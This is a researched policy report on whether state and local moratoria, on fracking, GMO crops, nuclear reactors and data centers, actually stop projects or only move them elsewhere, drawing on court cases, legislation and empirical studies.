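In August 2011 the town of Dryden, New York, amended its zoning ordinance to prohibit all oil and gas exploration and extraction. Norse Energy, which, with its predecessors, had been acquiring gas leases there since 2006, sued. It relied on a state statute that superseded local laws "relating to the regulation of the oil, gas and solution mining industries." The company and its allies argued that a state energy policy could not work if each of New York's 932 towns had its own rules.

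New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided the case in *Matter of Wallach v Town of Dryden* (2014), together with a challenge to a similar ban in Middlefield. It applied a distinction it had drawn when considering a similar clause in an earlier case about gravel mines. The state controlled how companies drilled, but towns could decide where to allow drilling and could ban it entirely within their borders. The court said it would override local zoning only if the legislature had clearly expressed that intention. Five judges joined the ruling and two dissented.

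The trial court did strike down one clause of Dryden's ordinance, which declared state and federal drilling permits invalid. A town could stop a company from using land for drilling but could not cancel another government's permit.

The ruling in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden* had little immediate effect on drilling, because New York already had a statewide moratorium on high-volume fracking and turned it into a ban within months. Hall (2014), in *Wallach v. Town of Dryden and Local Control of Hydraulic Fracturing*, saw the ruling as a sign to people elsewhere that towns could put up serious barriers to fracking. But the court was interpreting a New York statute, and its decision did not bind courts in other states.

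Colorado's courts reached the opposite conclusion. Longmont's voters banned fracking in 2012, and voters in Fort Collins adopted a five-year moratorium in 2013. The Colorado Oil and Gas Association, an industry group, sued both cities. In 2016 the Colorado Supreme Court struck down both measures, although the state's oil and gas statute had no clause expressly overriding them. The court found that the ban, and even the temporary moratorium, would materially impede the state's interest in efficient and responsible oil and gas development.

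In 2019 Colorado's legislature changed the law the court had applied. Senate Bill 181 gave local governments authority over where wells could go and let them adopt rules stricter than the state's if those rules were necessary and reasonable. It also removed the instruction for state regulators to foster oil and gas development. It did not expressly restore the power to ban fracking.

Texas legislators acted before the courts could rule. Voters in Denton, a city that already had many gas wells, banned fracking in November 2014, and the state's oil industry association and its General Land Office sued the next day. In May 2015 the governor signed House Bill 40, which gave the state control over oil and gas operations. Cities could still regulate surface matters such as traffic, noise, lighting and setbacks, but only through commercially reasonable rules that did not effectively prohibit drilling.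 Denton repealed its ban in June. The Texas law was nearly the reverse of New York's rule, since cities could regulate some surface operations but could no longer ban drilling.

Zoning was therefore a good defense in New York, but a legislature can take zoning power back from a city if it dislikes how the city uses it. After Texas did this, Denton's reasons for its ban no longer mattered much.

### Crops and food labels

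Three Hawaii counties restricted genetically modified crops or the pesticides used on them. In 2014 Maui's voters approved the strictest measure, a moratorium on growing the crops until the county had studied their effects on health and the environment. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in November 2016 that the counties could not enforce their restrictions.

The grounds differed by type of crop. The federal Plant Protection Act preempted Maui's measure as it applied to experimental crops that the Department of Agriculture still regulated as potential plant pests. It did not bar local restrictions on crops that the department had cleared for commercial growing. For those, the court found Hawaii's own agriculture laws so comprehensive that counties could not add restrictions. The state legislature could still have restricted commercial crops, or let counties do so. Maui never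 enforced its moratorium.

Vermont's labeling law, a market-based restriction, required labels on food produced with genetic engineering and sold in the state, wherever the manufacturer was. A federal judge refused to block it in 2015, and it took effect on July 1, 2016. Congress then passed a national disclosure standard that barred states from keeping their own labeling rules, and the president signed it on July 29. Food companies had a stronger reason to seek a federal law against Vermont's rule than against a local growing ban, because one small state's rule could force them to change labels or distribution across the country.

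### Why the project that starts the fight often survives

A restriction that courts uphold may still not apply to the project that prompted it, because the developer may already have a vested right to build under the earlier rules. States differ on when that right begins. In many states, the developer must have a permit and must have spent substantial money or begun building in good faith. Washington and Texas protect some projects as soon as the developer files an application.

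Suppose a developer files a complete application in January, residents learn of it at a hearing in March, and the county declares a moratorium on new applications in May. If state law protects a project once a complete application is filed, the January project continues, and the moratorium covers only developers who apply later. If state law protects a project only once it has a permit and construction is well under way, the county may be able to stop the January project too, provided it acts before that point.

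North Carolina's moratorium statute generally exempts certain projects from a pause, including those with a valid building permit and those whose application for a special use permit the local government has accepted as complete. The exemption does not apply when there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. Elsewhere, councils may exempt pending projects to avoid a lawsuit, and Birmingham and Independence exempted projects already under review.

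Money spent before the application gives much less protection. Pacific Gas and Electric had spent at least $10 million before it gave notice that it intended to apply for certification, and California could still refuse to certify the plant. A data center developer who has only an option on the land is in a similar position.

Developers can also claim that a moratorium takes their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), which concerned bans lasting 32 months in total, the Supreme Court held that a temporary building ban is not automatically a taking. But the Court suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, which gives a cautious county a reason to limit its moratorium to twelve months.

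### Texas counties and data centers

The dispute in Texas is about whether counties had the power to declare a moratorium. The Texas Attorney General's *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023) addressed the question after Franklin County proposed a moratorium on solar farms. It starts from the rule that a Texas county has only the powers that state law grants expressly or by necessary implication. No statute specifically authorized a solar moratorium, so the office considered the powers the county had cited.

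The county's authority over roads covered matters such as access, traffic and heavy trucks, but did not allow it to halt building on private land. A public health statute let counties "enforce" laws, which the office read as enforcing existing laws rather than making new ones. A court would probably find a moratorium based on either power invalid. But the office did not examine every power a county might have, and its opinion does not bind courts. In The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023), a lawyer for residents fighting solar projects said that a properly drafted moratorium could still be enforceable.

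Data centers raised the question again. In February 2026, Hood County's commissioners twice voted down a moratorium and decided to ask the attorney general whether they could impose one, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026). Shortly before one vote, they learned that two state lawmakers had written to the attorney general, urging him to investigate counties that tried to impose moratoria. One of the lawmakers, Senator Paul Bettencourt, said that counties lacked the constitutional authority to impose building moratoria, as Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers* reported. Delta County also sent the attorney general seven questions about solar, wind, batteries and data centers, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*.

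Hood County was still waiting for an answer on August 11, 2026. Love (2026) reported in *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* that Attorney General Ken Paxton's Senate campaign had received at least $448,000 from data center executives and political action committees.

Hill County, south of Dallas, went ahead without an opinion. In May 2026 it approved a one-year moratorium on data centers and energy storage, after several developers had approached it within a few weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued for $100 million on May 27, arguing that the county had exceeded its powers and put the company's application for a grid connection at risk. On June 4 the commissioners unanimously ended the moratorium and adopted a checklist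 of requirements for developers instead.

The county rescinded its moratorium before any court had ruled, because a $100 million claim is a serious threat to a rural government even if the county might win. *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026) reported that the county's top official, Shane Brassell, still considered the pause a success. He said that some less desirable projects had left the county and that officials had gained time to write the checklist. A moratorium of doubtful legality can therefore still drive away some projects, though Brassell did not say whether those developers had the land and power to build, or where they went.

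A county can also slow a project through ordinary review. In July 2026 a Hood County judge dismissed a lawsuit by developers seeking automatic approval of two data centers, and the county could continue reviewing the projects (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*).

Texas cities have a better legal position than counties because they can zone. San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, became the first Texas city to ban data centers by making them ineligible under its zoning rules. Land experts told Ma (2026, *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*) that cities could succeed this way where counties had struggled. The ban soon drew the promise of a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

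If cities can refuse data centers and counties cannot, developers have a reason to build outside city limits. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in the state, nearly half of them in unincorporated areas. According to Goldenstein, only 12 percent of existing data centers are in such areas. Cheap land and room for large campuses could explain much of that shift, so the shift does not measure displacement by city rules.

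The state legislature could still override cities, as it did after Denton, or give counties more power. In June, Governor Greg Abbott called for a ban on data center development in rural Texas (Goldenstein and Guo, 2026, *Abbott calls for ban on data center development in rural Texas*). By August, efforts to regulate the industry had made little progress because state leaders were divided (Hunt and McAfee, 2026, *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans*).

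### North Carolina's limit on downzoning

North Carolina lets local governments declare moratoria but has made some permanent restrictions much harder to adopt. In December 2024 its legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill that, among other things, barred local governments from downzoning land without the written consent of every affected owner. The state's definition of downzoning includes reducing the allowed density of development or cutting the list of permitted uses.

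Under that law, a county could pause data centers for a year and then be unable to remove them from the permitted uses in an industrial zone, because a single owner could refuse consent. The limit matters less where a developer needs the land rezoned first, because a council that refuses the request leaves the existing rules in place and so has not downzoned anything. The law therefore mainly protects projects on land already zoned for them, which are also among the easiest to start quickly.

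### Laws about AI models

Federal attempts to override state AI laws have mostly concerned rules that apply to AI companies. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A zoning ordinance, by contrast, controls a building regardless of which models run inside it.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred the enforcement of state laws regulating AI models and systems for ten years, with some exceptions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. The order also called for a federal law to preempt state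 AI rules that conflicted with its policy.

The order said that the proposed law should not preempt state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. A federal law written that way could displace California's rules for AI developers and leave a county's data center moratorium in place. The order itself cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that existing federal law or the Constitution forbids it.

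The nuclear cases suggest that if Congress gave a federal agency exclusive authority over the safety of AI models, the reason a state gave for a data center moratorium could matter. A state that cited the dangers of advanced AI would risk intruding on that federal authority, as Vermont did. If Congress had left electricity costs and water to the states, a state that cited either one could defend the same moratorium much as California defended its own.

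## Nuclear power: whether state bans or costs stopped the reactors

California passed its moratorium on new nuclear plants in 1976, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Nobody has started building a commercial reactor in the state since the law passed. But utilities across the country gave up on new reactors in the same years, including in states that welcomed them, so California might have the same plants today without a moratorium.

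### The laws and the plants they spared

California's moratorium still stands because no federal agency has yet approved a permanent disposal method for high-level waste. If the state's Energy Commission reports that such a method exists, the legislature has 100 days to reject the finding, according to *State Laws Limiting the Construction of New Nuclear Power Plants* (Lovell, 2006), a memo for Wisconsin legislators.

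Most utilities supported the 1976 legislation. They hoped it would head off Proposition 15, a ballot measure on nuclear power that voters soon rejected, according to San Diego State University's *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*. The companies apparently expected the moratorium to harm them less than the ballot measure would.

The law also spared the plants in which companies had already invested heavily. *Cal. Public Resources Code § 25524.2* exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The Independent Institute (2026) notes that companies were still building them when the moratorium began. The San Onofre units opened in 1983 and 1984 and the Diablo Canyon units in 1985 and 1986, so California gained about 4.4 GW of new nuclear capacity in its first ten years under the moratorium.

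Other states adopted restrictions over the next two decades. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, counts fourteen states in all, though totals vary with the definition of a restriction. The table shows the main laws, with conditions mostly as Lovell described them in 2006.

| State | Adopted | Condition for a new reactor | Repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1970s | Safe, federally acceptable method of waste disposal | 2026 |
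| Rhode Island | 1974 | Approval by the legislature | |
| Vermont | 1975 | Approval by the legislature | |
| California | 1976 | Federally approved means of waste disposal | |
| Hawaii | 1978 | Approval by the legislature, under the state constitution | |
| Montana | 1978 | Proof that waste will not escape, and a statewide vote | 2021 |
| Connecticut | 1979 | Federally approved means of waste disposal | |
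| Oregon | 1980 | Licensed waste repository, and a statewide vote | |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Working waste facility, other findings, and a statewide vote | |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Adequate waste facility, and an economic advantage for customers | 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Federally approved means of waste disposal | 2017 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Federally approved means of waste disposal, or the legislature's approval | 2023 in part, then 2025 |
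| Minnesota | 1994 | None; the state bans new reactors outright | |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Waste facility open for two years, and a plant that customers can afford | 2022 |

Eight of these fourteen laws date from after 1978, the last year an American utility ordered a reactor until this century. There were no new orders for them to stop when they passed.

### Palo Verde and Sundesert

The Palo Verde plant, west of Phoenix, was planned before California passed its moratorium, so it is not a clear case of displacement, even though California utilities own more than a quarter of it and take their share of its power across the state line. Five utilities from Arizona, New Mexico and Texas agreed to build it in August 1973. Southern California Edison joined in August 1975 by taking over the share of one of the five, Tucson Electric Power, according to the *ANPP High Voltage Switchyard Participation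 Agreement* (1981). California's moratorium came ten months later. Edison may have expected tighter rules at home when it joined, but the original five utilities had already decided to build the plant.

The other California shares came later, as Arizona Public Service's *Decommissioning Funding Status Report* (1999) shows.

| Owner | Home state | Share in 1981 (%) | Share in 1999 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
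| Arizona Public Service | Arizona | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Salt River Project | Arizona | 29.1 | 17.49 |
| El Paso Electric | Texas | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Southern California Edison | California | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Public Service Company of New Mexico | New Mexico | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Southern California Public Power Authority | California | none | 5.91 |
| Los Angeles Department of Water and Power | California | none | 5.70 |

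California's total share rose from 15.8 to 27.41 percent, exactly as much as Salt River Project's share fell. The two new owners changed the plant's ownership but did not add a reactor.

Two further reactors planned for the same site are a better test, because California companies tried to join them after the moratorium had blocked a project in California. San Diego Gas & Electric had been planning that project, the Sundesert plant, since 1972. In 1975 it bought land near Blythe, in the California desert, and in February 1976, a few months before the moratorium passed, it filed its first papers with the Energy Commission. Sundesert was to have two reactors of 974 megawatts each. *California's N-power fate turns on Sundesert outcome* reported that the commission cut the project in half and attached 49 conditions. The company still needed the legislature to exempt it from the moratorium. A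 key committee refused by nine votes to four in May 1978, according to Hutchison's *California may drop nuclear-power plans*. The company canceled Sundesert that year.

In November it asked state regulators for permission to take part in Palo Verde units 4 and 5, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Order of Dismissal* (1979) shows. Edison applied to join the project the following May. The companies planning the two units had already committed 60.9 percent of the output to buyers outside Arizona. The Arizona Power Authority, a state agency, objected in comments to federal regulators that Arizona should keep more of the benefit (Youngblood, 1978).

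On July 16, 1979, Arizona Public Service dropped both units. The California Public Utilities Commission then dismissed Edison's application because there was no longer a project to join.

As the relocation view predicts, San Diego Gas & Electric looked for a site across the border within months of losing its own. The replacement failed for a reason unrelated to California's law. The federal government's energy statistics agency attributes the cancellation of units 4 and 5 to lower forecasts of electricity demand. Sundesert would have faced the same slowdown in demand even if California had exempted it.

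### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers every reactor that American utilities ordered and then canceled through 1982. These 100 reactors had almost 110 GW of capacity, or 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity that utilities had ordered.

Reactor orders collapsed before most of the state laws passed. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only four in 1975, the year before California's moratorium. They ordered nine more over the next three years and then stopped. They eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1973. The next order that produced a working reactor was for Vogtle 3 in Georgia, which came online in 2023.

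The agency collected the reasons for each cancellation from the utilities or, for the most expensive ones, from state regulators' decisions. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the 100 cancellations and trouble raising money to 44. Regulatory changes or uncertainty contributed to 37, and a loss of cost advantage over other plants to 18. State authorities refused to certify six. Most cancellations had more than one reason, so these counts don't measure how much each reason mattered. A utility might also prefer to blame regulators rather than its own forecasts.

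Industry data support the two most common explanations. Before the 1973 oil embargo, regional forecasts had peak demand growing by about 7 percent a year or more, enough to double the country's need for power plants in a decade. By 1982, the forecasts ranged from 1.8 to 4.2 percent a year. By 1980, a reactor that had seemed urgent in 1972 could be ten years ahead of demand.

Slower growth also hurt coal, oil and gas plants, yet utilities canceled only 39 of those, with about 23 GW of capacity. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more and took up to a decade to license and build. For much of that time, utilities earned accounting credits instead of cash on the money they had put into construction. Construction costs and interest rates were rising, and investors were losing confidence. In a sample of utilities, the share with bond ratings above Baa, the lowest investment grade,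 fell from 89 percent in 1965 to 37 percent in 1980.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, came too late to explain the collapse in orders. Utilities had placed their last order the year before and had already canceled 52 reactors. But the accident made it harder to finish the remaining reactors. Federal regulators stopped issuing operating licenses for ten months, and then required an approved emergency evacuation plan before licensing a plant.

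Utilities also canceled many reactors in states that had no law restricting them. Five utilities in the Southeast (Duke Power, Carolina Power and Light, Virginia Electric Power, Alabama Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority) canceled 22 reactors, and none of their home states appears in Lovell's survey of restrictions. The Energy Information Administration ties only four cancellations to California's moratorium, two at Sundesert and two at Pacific Gas and Electric's Stanislaus site. Those four reactors would have supplied 4.3 GW, about 4 percent of the capacity canceled nationwide. Oregon's 1980 law may have helped to stop two more at Pebble Springs, though the agency attributes those cancellations to other causes.

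California utilities had also canceled three reactors, at Malibu and Vidal, before the state had a moratorium.

The R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* argues that state laws reduced reactor construction. The institute, which favors free markets, compares twelve states that restrict reactors with the rest of the country. The twelve have 27 percent of the nation's electricity customers but, by the institute's count, only 14 of the 92 reactors, or 15 percent. That count seems to leave out Illinois, which has 11 reactors and whose customers are included in the 27 percent. With Illinois, the twelve states have 25 reactors, or 27 percent of the total. The institute's table also shows that they produced 29 percent of nuclear generation since 2001.

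Even the corrected comparison is a poor test of the laws' effect, because utilities chose the sites of most of these reactors before the restrictions existed. The collapse of orders in states without restrictions is better evidence, and it suggests that the moratoria themselves stopped little construction.

The moratorium may have had some effect. The Energy Information Administration notes that regulation can lengthen planning and raise costs until a reactor loses its advantage over a coal plant, and the moratorium would have made it riskier to continue with Stanislaus or Sundesert. Without it, their owners might have persisted for a few more years. Given what happened elsewhere, they would probably still have canceled, after spending more. Utilities spent about $10 billion on the 100 canceled reactors, and customers and taxpayers bore most of the losses that regulators had allocated by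 1983.

### Shoreham: a finished plant that never opened

A local government on Long Island helped stop a reactor that its owner had already built. In 1973, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) began building the Shoreham plant, a reactor of about 0.8 GW in Suffolk County, New York. It was essentially complete by 1984.

The evacuation rule adopted after Three Mile Island gave Suffolk County new power over the Shoreham plant, because an evacuation depends on police, road crews and bus drivers, many of whom work for local government. In February 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the plant. The county refused to take part in any evacuation plan, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. LILCO then wrote its own plan, in which company employees would direct traffic.

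Federal law kept Suffolk County from banning the reactor on safety grounds, but the county could refuse to provide police for an evacuation plan, and a federal court upheld its right to do so. LILCO could not move the project to a more cooperative county because the reactor was already built, and the plan had to cover the people who lived around it.

The federal government tried for several years to overcome the refusal. It let LILCO test the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power from 1985. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules so that it could license a plant without local cooperation, and in 1988 President Ronald Reagan ordered federal agencies to step in where state and local officials would not plan for emergencies. The commission granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989.

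By then LILCO had agreed to give up the plant. It had spent more than $5 billion on a reactor that never supplied commercial power, and it needed the state's permission to raise electricity rates. Under a settlement with Cuomo, the company sold Shoreham to the state for one dollar, and the state allowed the rate increases, which left customers paying most of the plant's cost.

The county's refusal delayed the license for six years, and that delay, combined with the state's control over LILCO's income, led to the abandonment of a finished reactor. Its capacity was not moved elsewhere. Long Island got its electricity from other plants instead, many of them burning oil or gas.

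The same tactic failed at Seabrook, in New Hampshire, where the state government, unlike New York's, wanted the plant to run. Part of the evacuation zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to submit an evacuation plan. The delay helped push the plant's main owner into bankruptcy, but the federal rule change came in time for Seabrook to open in 1990.

### What replaced San Onofre

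The loss of San Onofre in 2012, though not caused by a ban, shows in more detail what happens to a power system when it loses a reactor. That January, a tube leaked in one of the plant's two working reactors while the other was down for maintenance. Inspectors found unexpected wear in both units' new steam generators. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced in June 2013 that it would retire them.

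Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman studied the consequences in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure* (2016). They used hourly records from before the outage to estimate how much each power plant produced at each level of demand, then calculated which plants would have produced more if the system had suddenly needed another 2.2 GW. They compared that prediction with what the plants did after the closure to see where limits on power lines had forced more expensive plants to run. Simply comparing California before and after the outage would have been misleading, because 2012 was also a dry year with less hydropower, and the price of gas had changed.

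Gas plants inside California replaced most of the missing electricity. Over the first twelve months, generating costs rose by about $350 million and carbon dioxide emissions by roughly 9 million metric tons. Power lines could not carry enough cheap electricity from the north of the state to the south, so southern plants had to make up more of the shortfall than they would have based on cost alone.

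Over the longer term, companies built new plants. Wikipedia's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* lists 1.8 GW of new gas plants and 0.25 GW of energy storage as replacements for the 2.2 GW of nuclear capacity that closed.

This is strong evidence of substitution, partly because a mechanical failure caused the outage. When a utility closes a reactor because power prices have fallen, it is hard to separate the effect of the closure from the effect of the prices. The result is less informative about a moratorium, which gives utilities years to choose coal, gas or conservation in place of a reactor that has not been built. Demand may also turn out lower than they expected. In 1983 the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the canceled reactors, if finished, would mainly have replaced oil and gas generation, which suggests that fossil fuels were the usual substitute then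 too.

### After the repeals

Repealing a moratorium should bring orders for new reactors if the moratorium was the main obstacle. Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its law, in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, according to the Department of Energy. Illinois partly lifted its moratorium in 2023, though the Nuclear Innovation Alliance dates the repeal to 2025. New Jersey followed in April 2026. *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the state's regulators can now approve a plant that stores its waste in line with federal rules.

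By the fall of 2026, apparently none of the six states yet had a firm order for a commercial reactor. Kentucky's legislature did little about nuclear power for years after the state's repeal. Between 2022 and 2024 it passed laws to study funding, create a nuclear development authority and prepare regulators to approve sites, according to GAIN's *State Nuclear Policies* (2025), a review from a federal program that supports the industry. New Jersey moved faster, and in July 2026, three months after its repeal, the governor signed a law setting up a competition to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026).

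Tennessee, which never had a moratorium according to Lovell's survey, was further along. In September 2026, federal regulators approved construction of a small modular reactor there, a design meant to be smaller and quicker to build than older plants. It was the first such permit in the country, according to *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026).

Wisconsin and Kentucky repealed their moratoria about a decade ago, and their experience suggests that the bans were stopping little by then. The later repeals are too recent to judge, since planning a reactor takes years. The remaining moratoria could stop more, because utilities and technology companies are now urgently looking for new sources of power.

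A new reactor in Rhode Island still needs the legislature's approval, but the state can buy power from existing reactors in neighboring states, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group.

California is reconsidering its moratorium on new reactors. Ralph Cavanagh, who represented an environmental group in negotiating an earlier agreement to close Diablo Canyon, doubts that repeal would lead to new plants. He said in Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026) that no utility or independent power producer in the state had shown any interest in building more reactors, given the cost. Rochelle Becker, who campaigns against nuclear power, thinks the push comes from people who need electricity for AI and data centers. If one of them offered to pay for a reactor in California, the moratorium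 could block it.

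## Fracking: New York's ban and Pennsylvania's wells

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, pumps fluid into a well at enough pressure to crack the surrounding rock, so the oil or gas inside can flow out. Companies combine it with horizontal drilling, in which the well turns sideways and runs a long way through the layer that holds the gas.

With reactors, it was hard to separate the effect of a state's law from the effect of rising costs, because utilities were giving up on reactors everywhere. Fracking offers a better test, and the closest thing to a natural experiment among these technologies. The Marcellus Shale, one of the country's largest gas formations, lies under both northern Pennsylvania and southern New York. Pennsylvania let companies frack it on a large scale, while New York did not.

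The shale gets shallower as it runs north from Pennsylvania into New York, and shallower shale tends to hold gas at lower pressure. But Frei and Furchtgott-Roth (2025), in *Hydraulic Fracturing and Economic Outcomes*, a study for the Heritage Foundation, argue that New York's southern counties, like northeastern Pennsylvania, have access to some of the shale's thickest sections.

### Six years of review, then a ban

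New York's Department of Environmental Conservation began a review of high-volume fracking in 2008 and issued no permits for it during the review. Crowell & Moring's *New York Issues Statewide Fracking Ban* (2014), a law firm's note to clients, calls this a de facto moratorium. In December 2010 Governor David Paterson ordered a formal halt until July 1, 2011, but the review continued long after that.

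The department was still deciding whether to allow fracking. In 2011 and 2012 it published draft rules that would have allowed it in much of the state, but not in the New York City and Syracuse watersheds or within 500 feet of 18 major aquifers. In September 2012, before it finished revising the rules, it asked the Department of Health to check its work. The review found that that work had not properly dealt with the risks to public health, and on December 17, 2014, Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban. The ban became official in June 2015, and the legislature wrote it into statute in 2020.

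Pennsylvania's gas industry grew throughout this period. The output figures below are rounded from the Energy Information Administration's annual data.

| Year | New York's step | Pennsylvania's gas output (trillion cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Review begins and permits stop | about 0.2 |
| 2010 | Governor orders a formal halt | about 0.6 |
| 2014 | Governor announces a ban | just over 4 |
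| 2015 | Ban becomes official | about 4.8 |
| 2020 | Legislature makes the ban a statute | about 7 |

New York's fracking ban restricts how gas is produced but not its use. The state's homes, businesses and power plants still burn more than a trillion cubic feet a year, nearly all of it from other states.

The ban became an issue again in the 2026 campaign for governor. The Republican candidate, Bruce Blakeman, raised the possibility of repealing it, while Governor Kathy Hochul said she would not allow fracking (Dalban, 2026, *As Trump Backs a Gas Pipeline*).

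### What researchers found at the border

The U.S. Geological Survey's *A Comparison of Hydrocarbon-Related Landscape Disturbance Patterns Along the New York-Pennsylvania Border* (2019) used aerial images of five counties on each side of the border. The researchers mapped well sites, roads, pipelines and other land that the oil and gas industry had disturbed, and tracked changes between 2004 and 2013. They found 13,688 disturbed hectares in Pennsylvania and 3,841 in New York.

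Pennsylvania's disturbed area was about three and a half times New York's, but the ban does not account for the whole difference. Companies have drilled for oil and gas in both states for more than a century, and the totals include sites cleared decades earlier, which is why New York's figure is well above zero. Each site disturbed a similar area, 1.6 hectares in Pennsylvania and 1.2 in New York, so most of the gap comes from Pennsylvania having more sites. The images also end in 2013, before much of Pennsylvania's growth in output.

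Frei and Furchtgott-Roth tried to estimate how much the ban cost New York. They compared seven New York counties with seven in Pennsylvania from 2002 to 2022 using difference-in-differences, the standard method that Butts examined. After 2010, gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the New York counties fell about $11,000 behind that in the Pennsylvania counties. They describe this as money that New York residents lost, and urge lawmakers to lift the ban. The Heritage Foundation is a conservative research organization, and one of the two researchers had already argued in 2013 that New York would gain from fracking.

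In the paper's figures, the gap in GDP per person had grown to more than $23,000 by 2022, and all of it came from one sector. The $11,000 is therefore not a loss of income in the ordinary sense.

| 2022, per person | Pennsylvania counties | New York counties |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $74,490 | $50,971 |
| GDP from mining and natural resources | $25,116 | $543 |
| GDP from everything else | $49,374 | $50,428 |

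GDP counts the value of gas in the county where the well is, even if most of the money goes to shareholders in Texas. Employment per person was almost the same on the two sides in 2022, at 0.496 and 0.492, and income per person on tax returns differed by about 5 percent. Fracking may still have helped other businesses in Pennsylvania, because those counties began well behind New York's in everything except mining and had nearly caught up by the end. But the benefit to residents was clearly much smaller than the headline figure.

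The paper's difference-in-differences method assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed parallel paths without the ban. The paper acknowledges this assumption but relies on statistical controls rather than testing it. It dates the ban to 2010, although New York had stopped issuing permits in 2008 and Pennsylvania's counties had already overtaken New York's in GDP per person in 2009. It also argues that the general rise in GDP after 2010 was not statistically significant, which would support its interpretation, but its results table shows that the rise was highly significant.

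Another doubt is that applying the average Pennsylvania boom to all seven New York counties may exaggerate what they missed. Companies drilled 5,820 fracked wells in the seven Pennsylvania counties, but 86 percent of them are in Susquehanna, Bradford and Tioga. McKean and Potter, farther west, have 276 between them. Drilling in New York's western counties might have been closer to McKean's level than to Susquehanna's.

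House prices also provide evidence, because they reflect what buyers expect to happen. Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang (2015), in *Valuation of Expectations*, compared properties near the state line, using differences in the underlying shale to identify where drilling was most likely. They found that the moratorium lowered values by 23 percent for the New York properties most exposed to both the money and the nuisance of drilling. Ifft and Yu found that the 2008 moratorium also lowered farmland prices in New York's Southern Tier, the counties along the Pennsylvania line, by about $1,400 an acre.

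These price falls are good evidence that people at the time thought the moratorium made a real difference, because buyers would not pay less for a farm over a ban on drilling that nobody planned to do. But many of their expectations about drilling dated from 2008, when natural gas cost nearly $9 per million British thermal units (BTU), the standard unit of heat for pricing gas. By 2012 the average price was below $3, so some of the drilling that landowners had hoped for might never have been profitable.

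The price drop also does not show that every owner would have been better off with drilling. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins, 2015) used data from both states and found large losses in value for groundwater-dependent homes near shale gas wells. A farmer with mineral rights could collect royalties, while a neighbor without them had the truck traffic and the worry about the water but no royalties.

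Part of Pennsylvania is also off limits to fracking. The Delaware River Basin Commission, a joint body of four states and the federal government, held up fracking in its watershed from 2010 and banned it in 2021. Most of Wayne County is in that watershed. Frei and Furchtgott-Roth count five fracked wells in Wayne and 2,046 in Susquehanna County next door. The shale under Wayne may well be poorer, but companies had leased land there before the commission acted, which suggests they thought it worth trying.

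### Did New York's wells move to Pennsylvania?

None of these studies shows that the wells New York refused went to Pennsylvania instead. There would be a gap between the two states whether those wells were all drilled in Pennsylvania, all drilled in Texas, or never drilled.

New York's ban probably did not push much drilling into Pennsylvania. Companies had begun drilling there in earnest in 2007, the year before New York stopped issuing permits, and most would have drilled there whatever New York decided.

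The 2014 announcement also didn't produce a visible rush into Pennsylvania. Drilling in the seven Pennsylvania counties had peaked around 2011 and then slowed. Christopher Robart, an analyst at IHS Energy, predicted at the time that the ban would have little or no effect on companies already working in nearby states. In NHPR's *No Fracking In New York?*, he explained that they could work more cheaply where they had already invested than by starting from scratch in New York. The companies had been waiting for six years by then, so any that wanted to move had already had plenty of time. Low gas prices after 2014 would also have hidden a modest shift.

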